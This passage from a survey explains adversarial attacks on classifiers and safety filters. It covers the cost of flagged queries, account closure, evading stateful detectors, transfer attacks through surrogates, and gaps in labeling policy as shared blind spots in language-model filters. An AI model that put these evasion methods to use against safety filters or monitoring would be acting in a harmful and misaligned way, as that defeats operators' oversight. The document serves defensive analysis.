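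An attacker can learn more per flagged query by sending more queries that the classifier accepts. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 evenly spaced steps between an accepted picture and a rejected one. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it in about ten queries, of which five are flagged on average. Starting from the accepted picture and moving one step at a time can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Taking large steps and then small ones requires up to about 63 queries and two flags. The table applies the cost formula, counting an ordinary query as 1.

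| Search | Queries | Flags | Cost if a flag costs 10 | Cost if a flag costs 100 | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 60 | 510 | 50,010 |
| Large steps, then small | 63 | 2 | 83 | 263 | 20,063 |
| One step at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

Each search is the cheapest at one of the three prices. A defender who makes flags more expensive therefore raises the attacker's costs, but less than proportionally, because the attacker can switch to a search that produces fewer flags.

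Debenedetti and colleagues tried a similar change on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified attack needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The researchers converted flags into accounts using Meta's published policy, which restricts posting for one day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified attack 12. These accounts are hypothetical, because the detector itself imposed no penalties. The counts also assume that the attacker abandons an account at its first restriction, although they could wait a day and keep using it.

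An attacker who avoids flags too zealously can end up needing more accounts for accepted queries than for flagged ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, calculate that one of the modified attacks sends about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. On a platform that closes an account after ten violations and allows 2,400 posts a day, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. The accepted queries would require about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. With a single account, sending them all would take more than a year.

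The penalties in both papers are guesses, because platforms publish little about their enforcement. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the policies of Facebook and X that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The operator of a safety filter knows its own penalties, so it can calculate the cost of an attack more accurately than outside researchers.

### What happens on real cloud services

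Attacks that work on a researcher's own computer often do worse against an online service. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström ran attacks through cloud services and found considerably lower success rates than the published figures of over 95% within 1,000 queries. The longer version, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), attributes the difference to mistakes in how earlier researchers set up their tests.

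Some earlier attacks changed the picture after it was resized for the classifier, which an outsider cannot do. Others ignored the compression images undergo on the way to the service, which can erase small alterations. One attack sent pixel values that no real image can contain. The simplest attack that Wu and colleagues tested worked almost as well on the cloud as off it, but it succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting. Much of their testing used a service they built around well-known public classifiers, so it reproduces the practical obstacles of a cloud service but not a company's private model or its penalties.

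Debenedetti and colleagues also found the commercial detector much harder to fool than the models on their own machines. They attribute this to ordinary image files allowing only 256 levels of brightness per color. Compression and rounding don't affect text, but a deployed pipeline may still process a request before scoring it, and a test on a copy of the filter alone would miss any effect this processing had on the attack.

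Response time limits attackers less if they can send queries in parallel. A cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond, so 1,000 queries sent one after another take between 8 and 33 minutes. Wu and colleagues sent 20 queries to Google Cloud Vision at once and received all the responses in 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for a single query. They rewrote several attacks to send queries in parallel, which cut the total time by a factor of about five. Another service, Imagga, took nearly 22 seconds to answer 20 simultaneous queries, so the time saved depends on how the operator handles parallel requests.

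Query fees were a small obstacle for attackers who could see a filter's scores. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their attack that uses the filter's full scores would cost about $22 per image, and their label-only attack about $6,500. Hiding the scores would therefore deter many more attackers than the fee alone would.

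### Rate limits and account closure

A rate limit caps the number of queries each account can send in a given period. At 2,400 a day, the 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack would take one account more than three years, but Papernot and colleagues' 800 would use only a third of one day's allowance. The limit cannot be very low, because it must allow for the busiest honest customers. An attacker can also get 100 times the allowance by using 100 accounts.

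Closing accounts after a set number of flags targets attackers more precisely, since honest customers collect far fewer flags. But if a filter has a false-positive rate of 1% and the operator closes accounts at the fifth flag, a customer who never sends a harmful request will lose the account after 500 requests on average. The operator could instead count only flags that fall close together, such as five within 20 requests, which would almost never happen to that customer by chance. An attacker could respond by spacing out the harmful requests with harmless ones, which are cheap. Human review would spare more honest customers, but reviewers cost money and take time, during which the attacker can continue.

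Closing an attacker's account does little if they can easily open another. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a market for ready-made Facebook accounts. An operator can make new accounts harder to open by requiring a payment card or proof of identity, but this also turns away some honest customers.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) is more optimistic about monitoring, arguing that even the modified attacks, with a few hundred flagged queries, would give defenders ample warning. That is plausible if the flags all come from one account, but if they are spread across 50 accounts, defenders have to notice that the accounts are linked.

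### Detecting related queries

Query attacks usually send many slightly different versions of the same input, and an operator can look for this pattern even when the filter accepts each query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first such detector for image classifiers. It stores a compact description of each query an account sends, and the operator bans the account if a new query is too similar to the closest stored ones. The same idea can expose an attacker who is training a substitute. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the method that Papernot and colleagues used produces highly similar queries because it makes each new training image by slightly altering an old one.

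A detector that keeps a separate record for each account can't start checking an account's queries until it has stored a minimum number of them, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) lists the number of comparisons in Chen and colleagues' detector as 50. With that setting, an attacker who spread 800 queries evenly over 16 accounts would never trigger a check.

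*Blacklight* (2020) avoids this by comparing each query with a record of all users' queries and rejecting suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. It reduced the success of some leading attacks to zero, but later researchers found hard-label attacks that evade it, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Attackers can adapt by making each change large enough to keep successive queries below the similarity threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this weakness to any detector that compares queries one pair at a time. Larger changes probably make the search less efficient, so attacks that evade the detector may still need more queries.

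Results from malware detection show how much the design matters. In *MalProtect* (2023), a query attack evaded three earlier detectors of this kind more than 60% of the time in most cases on one dataset. It evaded the paper's proposed detector at most about 18% of the time. That figure should be treated as provisional, because defences often look better in their developers' own evaluations than in later ones by people trying to break them.

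These detectors also flag innocent users whose queries resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* gives the example of stills from a security camera. Chat services would face the same problem, since a business may send thousands of requests built from one template, and honest users often rephrase a question after a refusal. Attackers who write text also have more freedom than those who alter pictures, because two requests can mean the same thing while sharing few words. None of the experiments above tested a language model's safety filter, so it is unclear how well this monitoring would work there.

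Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that monitors queries cannot, by definition, detect an attack prepared without sending any.

### An example with account closures

An invented example shows how much protection account closure can give and how much that protection depends on the assumptions. Each attack attempt succeeds with probability 0.002. The filter flags a failed attempt with probability 0.5, and the operator closes the account at the fifth flag. All attempts are independent.

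An attempt then has three possible outcomes: success (0.002), a failure with a flag (0.499) and a failure without one (0.499). Failures without a flag don't affect the account, so they can be left out of the calculation. Among the remaining attempts, the share that are flagged is 0.499/0.501. The account closes before any success if five flagged attempts come first, so the chance of success per account is

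1 − (0.499/0.501)⁵ ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. On average the attacker needs 1/0.0198, or about 50 accounts. A rougher calculation agrees: an attacker needs 500 attempts on average, and an account lasts for about ten.

Fifty accounts is an average. The attacker has a 50% chance of success by the 35th account, a 63% chance by the 50th and a 95% chance by the 150th.

This result assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, which is implausible because the attacker sees the response to every attempt. If the chance of success per attempt instead rises by 0.002 with each new account, to 0.004 on the second, 0.006 on the third and so on, the average falls from 50 accounts to about 9. The attacker might also learn to avoid flags. If the filter flags only one failed attempt in ten, an account lasts for about 50 attempts and the average is about 11 accounts, even if the chance of success per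 attempt stays at 0.002.

The figure of 0.002 may also be an average over attackers with very different chances of success. If one attacker in ten has a method that succeeds with probability 0.02 per attempt and the other nine have no chance, the average is still 0.002, but the capable attacker needs only five or six accounts. A defender who estimates the probability by pooling many testers' attempts would overestimate how many accounts this attacker needs.

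Even if the estimate of 50 accounts is right, the cost of the attack depends on the price of each account. At 10 cents each, 50 accounts cost $5. If each one requires a new payment card and an identity check, at a combined $20, the total is $1,000, and the attacker also has to find 50 identities. The difference comes entirely from the sign-up process, since the filter is equally accurate in both cases.

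Finally, the calculation covers a single success. An attacker who wants answers to ten harmful questions, and has to find a separate attack for each, needs about 500 accounts. A universal attack that works on all ten takes about 50 accounts to find and few or no more to use. If the attacker publishes it, other people can use it without making the failed attempts that would have got their accounts closed.

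## Why an attack built on one model can work on another

A transfer-only attacker avoids the operator's monitoring while preparing, but has to guess how the target filter will respond. Attacks often transfer, even though two companies can train their filters separately, on different data and with different architectures. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this.

### What makes an attack transfer-only

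An attack is transfer-only if the target filter's responses have no effect on which inputs the attacker sends. The attacker may choose inputs using surrogates, public documentation and data they have collected, but not anything learned by querying the target. An attacker who submits 20 inputs is still transfer-only if they fixed the list beforehand. If they look at the first ten results before choosing the other ten, they are a hybrid attacker.

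A longer list of inputs still improves the attacker's odds. If each of 20 inputs had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one would get through 64% of the time. But inputs prepared on the same surrogate are unlikely to be independent and may all fail for the same reason.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, define a narrower threat model, which they call "transfer attack with public models". It rests on three assumptions:

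- The attacker has white-box access to all public models trained for the same task as the target, and can use any of them as a surrogate.
- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a neural network, perhaps because no suitable training set is public or because training would cost more than the attack is worth.
- The attacker can submit one or more finished inputs to the target but cannot run a query-based attack on it.

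A threat model that excludes query-based attacks suits tasks such as malware detection, where a failed attempt may immediately expose the attacker, and services that have other effective defences against those attacks. A chat service that only refuses harmful requests, and takes no action against the senders, fits neither description.

Together, the assumptions give the defender a finite list of attacks to test. Sitawarin and colleagues used 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, which makes 264 combinations for each dataset. If the attacker can train models, the list is no longer finite, because every new dataset or architecture produces another surrogate.

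Other researchers do let the attacker train a surrogate, often on the target's own training set. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, instead assume an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data or type of classifier and cannot query it, but can collect similar data and train a surrogate on that. In one experiment, they trained the target on 5,900 handwritten digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones. When they trained the surrogates on only a fifth of those digits, the attacks transferred about as well. An attacker may therefore need much less data than the defender had, at least for a task this simple.

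For safety filters, the assumption that attackers won't train their own surrogate model is probably the most doubtful of the three, since they can download both safety datasets and base models to fine-tune. A filter that withstands attacks built on every public surrogate may still fail against an attack built on a custom-trained one.

### The gradient account

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by comparing the loss gradients of the surrogate and target models. For a harmful input x, let L_S(x) and L_T(x) be the losses of the surrogate and the target, and let g_S and g_T be the gradients of those losses at x. A loss measures how wrong a classifier is, so for a harmful input it rises as the filter's score falls.

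A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about

δ · g_T.

With white-box access, the attacker would make δ point along g_T. A transfer-only attacker cannot compute g_T, so they take a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient instead:

δ = ε g_S / ‖g_S‖.

Putting this δ into the first expression gives

L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ ε (g_S · g_T) / ‖g_S‖ = ε‖g_T‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access θ is zero and the rise is ε‖g_T‖, so a transferred step achieves a fraction cos θ of what a white-box step of the same length would. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the target. If cos θ is negative, it makes the target more certain that the input is harmful.

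A linear example shows how much agreement an attacker needs. Suppose an image filter scores pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum of these brightnesses, and the weights form a vector of length 1. A forbidden picture scores 0.6 above the threshold. A step of length ε at angle θ to the direction that lowers the score fastest reduces it by ε cos θ, so the attacker needs a step of length 0.6/cos θ to reach the threshold.

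| Direction of the step | cos θ | Length needed | Change per pixel, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradient | 1 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| The surrogate's gradient | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| A random direction | about 0.01 | about 60 | about 0.6 |

A cosine of 0.3, or an angle of about 73 degrees, makes the step only a little over three times as long as it would be with perfect alignment, and a change of 0.02 per pixel is still hard to see. A random direction would require a change large enough to ruin the picture, and half of all random directions point the wrong way. The figure of 0.01 comes from the number of pixels. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with 10,000 components the average square is 1/10,000 and a typical component is about 1/100.

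The surrogate is therefore useful mainly because it does much better than chance. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) gives high dimension and local linearity as two common explanations for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), and notes that both may be right. The example relies on both, since thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one.

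The formula is exact only for linear classifiers. According to Demontis and colleagues, it is a fair approximation for small changes, and for larger ones if the target's loss curves little. It is least accurate for the attacks that have the most difficulty transferring, because a poorly aligned surrogate forces the attacker to take longer steps.

It also shows that the target matters, because the same step does more damage when ‖g_T‖ is larger. Demontis and colleagues found that, among classifiers of the same type, those trained with stronger regularization, a penalty that favors simpler functions, had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across types of classifier. Even in the linear example, doubling every weight and the threshold would double both the gradient and the margin of 0.6, so the attacker would need exactly the same step.

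To test this explanation, researchers trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines. When two classifiers' gradients were more closely aligned, the changes that fooled them were more similar, and attacks transferred between them came closer to matching the success of white-box attacks. Both relationships were statistically significant.

Attacks prepared on most of the other classifiers also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees, with small changes. The gradient formula doesn't explain this transfer. A tree's output changes only when some pixel crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no effect. But a small change can still cross a threshold. One tree tested whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

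An attacker can't measure cos θ without the target's weights, but the defender has those weights and can download public filters to compare. Comparing gradients is also much faster than running attacks. A high cosine would be a warning that a public model is a good surrogate, though a low one would be weaker evidence that it isn't, given the random forests.

### Shared predictive features

The gradient account does not explain why separately trained classifiers should have aligned gradients. An early answer, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that models trained for the same task learn similar functions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues more specifically that the models rely on the same fragile patterns in the data.

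Suppose that in a set of photographs, a faint texture measures +0.01 in every cat and −0.01 in every dog. A classifier could identify every animal correctly from the texture, but an attacker could reverse it with a change of 0.02, which is too faint to notice. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for input x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

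If non-robust features are real patterns, a classifier should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They slightly altered each training picture until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class.
2. They labeled the picture with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat".
3. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

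On a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, all pictures from a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned the visible features would get ordinary pictures wrong. The classifier trained on this version was still right 43.7% of the time. The alterations must have contained information useful for recognizing unaltered pictures.

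The evidence linking shared features to transfer comes from a smaller experiment. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabeled pictures made by attacking one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures, as we would expect if transfer depends on shared features. But five architectures is a small sample, and one that resembles the original network might score high on both measures for some other reason.

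Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran, who deliberately built adversarial examples that did not transfer. A classifier trained on them learned little. This supports the idea that transferable attacks contain useful features, but it also shows that a classifier can have its own weaknesses unrelated to those features.

Shared features may cause gradient alignment, so the two explanations are compatible. Suppose two linear classifiers each give equal weight to 100 unrelated features and have 30 of those features in common. The cosine between their weight vectors is then 30/100, or 0.3, the value in the table. Two classifiers could therefore differ in 70% of their features and still be useful surrogates for each other.

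The features need not be invisible to people, either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, which labels a computer would give to many adversarial images. *Defense That Attacks* also found that attacks transfer well between models trained on adversarial examples, training that should make them rely more on robust features. Attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates left these models with 48% accuracy, while attacks prepared on surrogates trained on adversarial examples left them with 13%. The paper suggests that this training gives models similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness. The gradient account offers another possible reason, since Demontis and colleagues found that attacks generally transfer better from surrogates with smoother losses.

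### Overlapping directions and a case where transfer fails

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that transferring an attack between two neural networks did not depend on finding one exact direction of change. For each handwritten digit, they looked for changes at right angles to one another that each fooled the first network. They found about 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these changes fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

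With a more complex type of network, they found only about 15 such directions, and about 2 of them transferred. But random mixtures fooled the second network 63% of the time, so counting directions at right angles evidently understates how much of the space two networks share.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions (rounded down, and never more than the number of dimensions) can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. In the linear example, an attacker allowed a step of length 2.0 needs a cosine of at least 0.3, so at most 11 such directions work. Doubling the permitted length to 4.0 halves the required cosine to 0.15 and raises the limit to 44. A large adversarial space may therefore reflect how much the attacker is allowed to change the input more than it reflects the classifier. The changes in the digit experiment were fairly large, equivalent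 to changing every pixel by about 18% of the brightness range.

Researchers have measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. Starting from an ordinary digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached one network's boundary after 1.64 units on average. A second network's boundary was a further 0.32 units away, or 0.63 if that network had been trained to resist attacks. An attacker who goes well past the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's as well. The gap was much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

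Two accurate classifiers can both be fragile without sharing their weaknesses, as a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues shows. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every picture so that their values had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. A quadratic model can use this pattern to tell the digits apart by multiplying the two values, but a linear model cannot use it because neither pixel is informative on its own.

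After retraining, each model was still easy to fool, but in a different way, and neither attack transferred to the other model. An attacker had to combine the two attacks to fool both models. Tramèr and colleagues don't know whether any real dataset has this property. The counterexample suggests that the filters in a pipeline are less likely to fail together if they depend on different evidence. Different architectures may not be enough.

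### Common data, base models and labeling rules

Learning from the same examples might also explain some of the weaknesses two classifiers share, but it can't explain all of them. Papernot and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into five non-overlapping parts and trained a neural network on each. Attacks made for any one network fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. Demontis and colleagues also trained their surrogates and targets on separate sets of pictures.

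In both experiments, however, the networks were trained on different pictures of digits from the same collection, which the same people had gathered, cropped and labeled. Neither experiment shows what would happen if two groups collected their data independently, as two filter developers might.

Tramèr and colleagues found more direct evidence that the data matter. They moved pictures of threes and sevens along the line between the average three and the average seven, without consulting any model. This reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43%. The same method on malware changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and reduced a neural network's accuracy from over 94% to 72%. An accurate classifier has to respond to the difference between the two classes, and some respond to it so simply that the averages are enough to fool them.

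For safety filters, a shared base model may matter as much as shared data. If two developers fine-tune the same published language model, both filters start with the same weights. Fine-tuning may change these only slightly, which would keep the filters' gradients similar. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above separated the effect of a shared base model from that of shared data.

An attack could transfer between filters that share no data or weights if their labeling rules have the same gap. Suppose two developers each write a policy that forbids help with fraudulent emails but omits fraudulent phone calls. Their labelers mark requests for scripts for such calls as harmless, and both filters learn to allow them. Both filters are applying their rules correctly, so more training on the same rules would not help. Developers who follow the same industry list of forbidden subjects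 would all inherit its omissions.

### Crowded representations

Two more recent papers look for the cause inside the network. A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction (of length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over every other feature i.

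The sum is interference from unrelated features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many together. For example, if 50 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.02, activating all of them at strength 1 raises the reading for feature j by 1.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used this idea to control how often attacks transferred between very small networks. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of synthetic data and tested 45 pairs of networks for each kind. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When some inputs tended to occur in pairs, the rate rose to 33%. When all the inputs were correlated, the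 networks arranged their features almost identically, and the rate was 98%.

Two networks provably share the same best attack directions if one network's arrangement of features is a rotation of the other's. Rotation leaves every overlap v_i · v_j unchanged, so the same features interfere with each other in both networks. When the networks had enough dimensions to give every class its own direction, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

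The evidence from larger image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues found that the patterns of overlap between classes had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across training runs, and that the changes made by successful attacks tended to follow these patterns. But their transfer rates come from the small synthetic networks. The networks in each comparison also shared an architecture and a data source, while two companies' filters may share neither. They claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

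Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and list transfer among the phenomena it might explain. Their experiments measure vulnerability rather than transfer. In small networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they could show only that training against attacks seemed to reduce superposition, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in such a model.

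Superposition and shared predictive features are compatible explanations, because correlations in the data can lead two networks both to learn the same features and to pack them together in the same way. The two explanations may call for different remedies, however. Giving a filter more dimensions might help if the cause is superposition, but if the cause is fragile features in the data, the filter would probably remain vulnerable as long as its developer trained it on the same data.

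### What may carry over to text

All of these experiments used images, malware features or synthetic data. How far their explanations apply to a language model's safety filter is largely conjecture.

The gradient explanation is the hardest to apply to text, because an attacker can't change text by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model turns each token into a vector, and a filter built on a language model has a gradient with respect to that vector. But an attacker who types requests can only change the vector by replacing the token with another. The new token's vector may be far from the old one, and the linear approximation given by the gradient may then be poor.

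Attacks can transfer even when the attacker cannot change the input in small steps. Demontis and colleagues repeated their experiment on Android malware, using 5,000 features that were each either present or absent. The attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any, so that the malware would still work. Attacks again transferred, and gradient alignment was again a good guide to how well they transferred. The comparison with text is imperfect, because a word's effect depends on the surrounding sentence much more than a feature's effect depends on the other features.

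Text may have an equivalent of cos θ. A defender could write 1,000 rewordings of some harmful requests and record how much each one changes the score from their own filter and from a public one. If the changes correlate strongly, rewordings that get past the public filter will probably get past the defender's too. This would measure agreement between the filters without gradients, but only for the kinds of rewording the defender included.

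A shared blind spot in meaning may matter more than any of this. Two filters have one when both give a low score to the same kind of harmful request. The policies that omitted phone fraud would create such a blind spot, as would a specialized field missing from both developers' training data. An attacker can find it without gradients by trying ordinary requests on a public filter. Because these requests keep their meaning, they are less likely than ones altered token by token to confuse the model behind the filter.

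The likely cause of transfer affects what the defender should change. Rebuilding a filter on a different base model might make its gradients less aligned with those of the model the attack was built on, but it would not close a gap in the policy. Adding labeled examples could close that gap, though it might not change the gradients much.

A developer could separate some of these causes by training four filters, one for each combination of two base models and two independently labeled datasets. If attacks transferred mainly between filters with the same base model, the more likely cause would be shared representations. If they transferred mainly between filters with the same dataset, the more likely cause would be the data or the labeling rules. If they transferred equally well between all four, the cause would probably be something common to the whole task, such as a subject that both sets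 of labeling rules left out.

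## How often transfer-only attacks succeed

Published success rates for transfer-only attacks range from over 90% to under 1%. The highest come from attacks on ordinary image classifiers that used other ordinary image classifiers as surrogates, and the lowest from a 2026 test of safety filters that screen images. Some of the spread reflects real differences between targets. The rest comes from how researchers chose their surrogates, how much they let the attacker change each input and what they counted as a success.

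### Nine attacks on 163 image classifiers

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 image models, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. About half of the targets were "defended", meaning trained or built to resist altered pictures. The pictures came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). An attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range in CIFAR-10 and 1.6% in ImageNet, and any wrong class counted as an error.

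The table gives the average error rate over the nine attacks. The last column is a range because the researchers tried three defended surrogates for each collection.

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70–28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43–21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58–32.38% |
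| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75–32.72% |

Attacks prepared on undefended surrogate models made undefended CIFAR-10 targets misclassify 77.41% of images on average. The strongest of the nine attacks reached 98.43%, and one barely worked. Without the two weakest attacks, the average is 92%. Defended CIFAR-10 targets misclassified between 14.82% and 21.28% of images, at most nine percentage points above their error rate with no attack.

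These error rates include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, which matters most for ImageNet. Of the pictures that undefended targets had classified correctly, the attacks caused errors on about 76% for CIFAR-10 and 44% for ImageNet, on average. For defended targets, the figures were about 10% and 6%, even with the most effective type of surrogate. ImageNet's figures may be lower partly because the attacker was limited to smaller changes.

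Attacks on defended models worked better when they were prepared on defended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack prepared on undefended surrogates raised the target's error rate by 4.61 percentage points, to 16.89%, while the best one prepared on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, to 29.47%. Testing only undefended surrogates would therefore have understated the best attack's added error by a factor of 3.73. On ImageNet, the corresponding increases were 3.67 and 8.15 points.

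An earlier comparison, *RobustBlack* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. It tested 13 attacks against eight defences on ImageNet and found that even advanced attacks performed poorly against simple defended models. It also found that attack success could vary widely depending on whether the surrogate's robustness matched the target's.

However, an attacker may not need an especially robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues selected ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least robust to the most, and used each to attack the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the attack's success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

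One attack, which retrains the surrogate before using it, did well even when the surrogate was defended and the target was not. With two of the three defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, it raised the error rate of undefended targets above 90%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the retraining weakens the surrogate's defence. If so, an attacker with only defended models could still produce a good surrogate for an undefended target.

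The closest equivalent to a defended classifier among safety filters is a filter trained on attempted attacks. If such a filter resists attacks prepared on public filters that lacked this training, its success may be due more to the choice of surrogates than to its own robustness. On the other hand, the surrogates and targets in these experiments were built for the same public image datasets, which probably helped the attacks. When a company trains its filter on private data with its own labeling rules, attackers have less information for building a similar surrogate.

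Robustness to transfer attacks can also depend on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame found that lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. They report a contrasting effect on query-based attacks, so a setting that helps against one kind of attacker may not help against the other.

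### How much the surrogate matters

*Defense That Attacks* also compared defended and undefended models on ImageNet, but reported much higher error rates. The table lists its accuracy figures converted to error rates.

| Surrogate | Target | Error rate in Fenaux and colleagues | Error rate in *Defense That Attacks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 57% | 67% |
| Defended | Undefended | 30–32% | 73% |
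| Undefended | Defended | 30% | 52% |
| Defended | Defended | 32–33% | 87% |

In both experiments, defended surrogates worked better than undefended ones against defended targets. Against undefended targets, defended surrogates did much worse in the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues but slightly better in *Defense That Attacks*.

The amount of permitted change may explain much of the disagreement. *Defense That Attacks* let the attacker change each pixel by up to 6.3% of its range, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used for ImageNet. A defended surrogate is hard to fool with small changes, so at the lower limit an attack may fail even on the surrogate, leaving little to transfer. At the higher limit, the attack can find changes that fool the surrogate, which may also fool many other models. The experiments also differ in that *Defense That Attacks* used a single attack for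 this comparison and trained all its defended models by the same method, which may have given them unusually similar weaknesses.

When both the surrogate and the target were defended, the two experiments found error rates of 33% and 87%, although both used the same set of images and neither let the attacker query the target. A single "transfer rate" for defended models would be meaningless without stating how much the attacker was allowed to change each image. The same problem is harder to see in text, where researchers have no agreed measure of how much an attacker has altered a request.

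The surrogate's design matters as well as its defences. In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues compared surrogates from the target's model family with surrogates from other families. Attacks transferred well within a family but much less well across families. They conclude that most of the apparent progress in this type of attack came from using similar surrogates rather than better algorithms. When the surrogates differed from the target, the published methods did worse than simple baselines.

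This casts some doubt on earlier success rates. The eight published attacks that Brau and colleagues list used between 3 and 20 surrogates each. An attack that uses 20 public models has a good chance of including a close relative of the target, especially if the researchers chose the target from the same public collection. Its success rate is then weak evidence of how well it would work against a target whose relatives are all private.

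An attacker who doesn't know the target's model family can use a varied set of surrogates. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao and colleagues (2025) derived conditions for successful transfer from several surrogates and tested them with 54 models. Attacks transferred better with more surrogates and with greater diversity among them. This is compatible with the drop across families in *TransferBench*, because a diverse set can still include a surrogate that resembles the target. A safety filter's vulnerability to transfer may therefore depend more on the public model most similar to it than on the average public filter.

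### A linear surrogate against language models

Similarity seemed to matter much less in an experiment on network traffic. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tested language models that read a text description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack and, if so, what kind. The attacker trained a surrogate on public labeled data, never queried the target, and could change only properties that the sender of the traffic controls.

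Li compared three types of surrogate on eight combinations of language model and dataset. The mean success rate was 0.505 for a linear surrogate, 0.501 for a tree-based one and 0.496 for a small neural network. None of these resembles a language model, and a linear classifier takes little computation to train. The result suggests that an attacker may need neither a large surrogate nor much computing power.

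Neither type of surrogate was consistently better, though the averages don't show this. On one combination, the tree-based surrogate succeeded 59% of the time and the linear one 40%. On another, the linear surrogate succeeded 42% of the time and the tree-based one 30%. An attacker who could use only one type might have a much lower success rate if they chose the wrong one.

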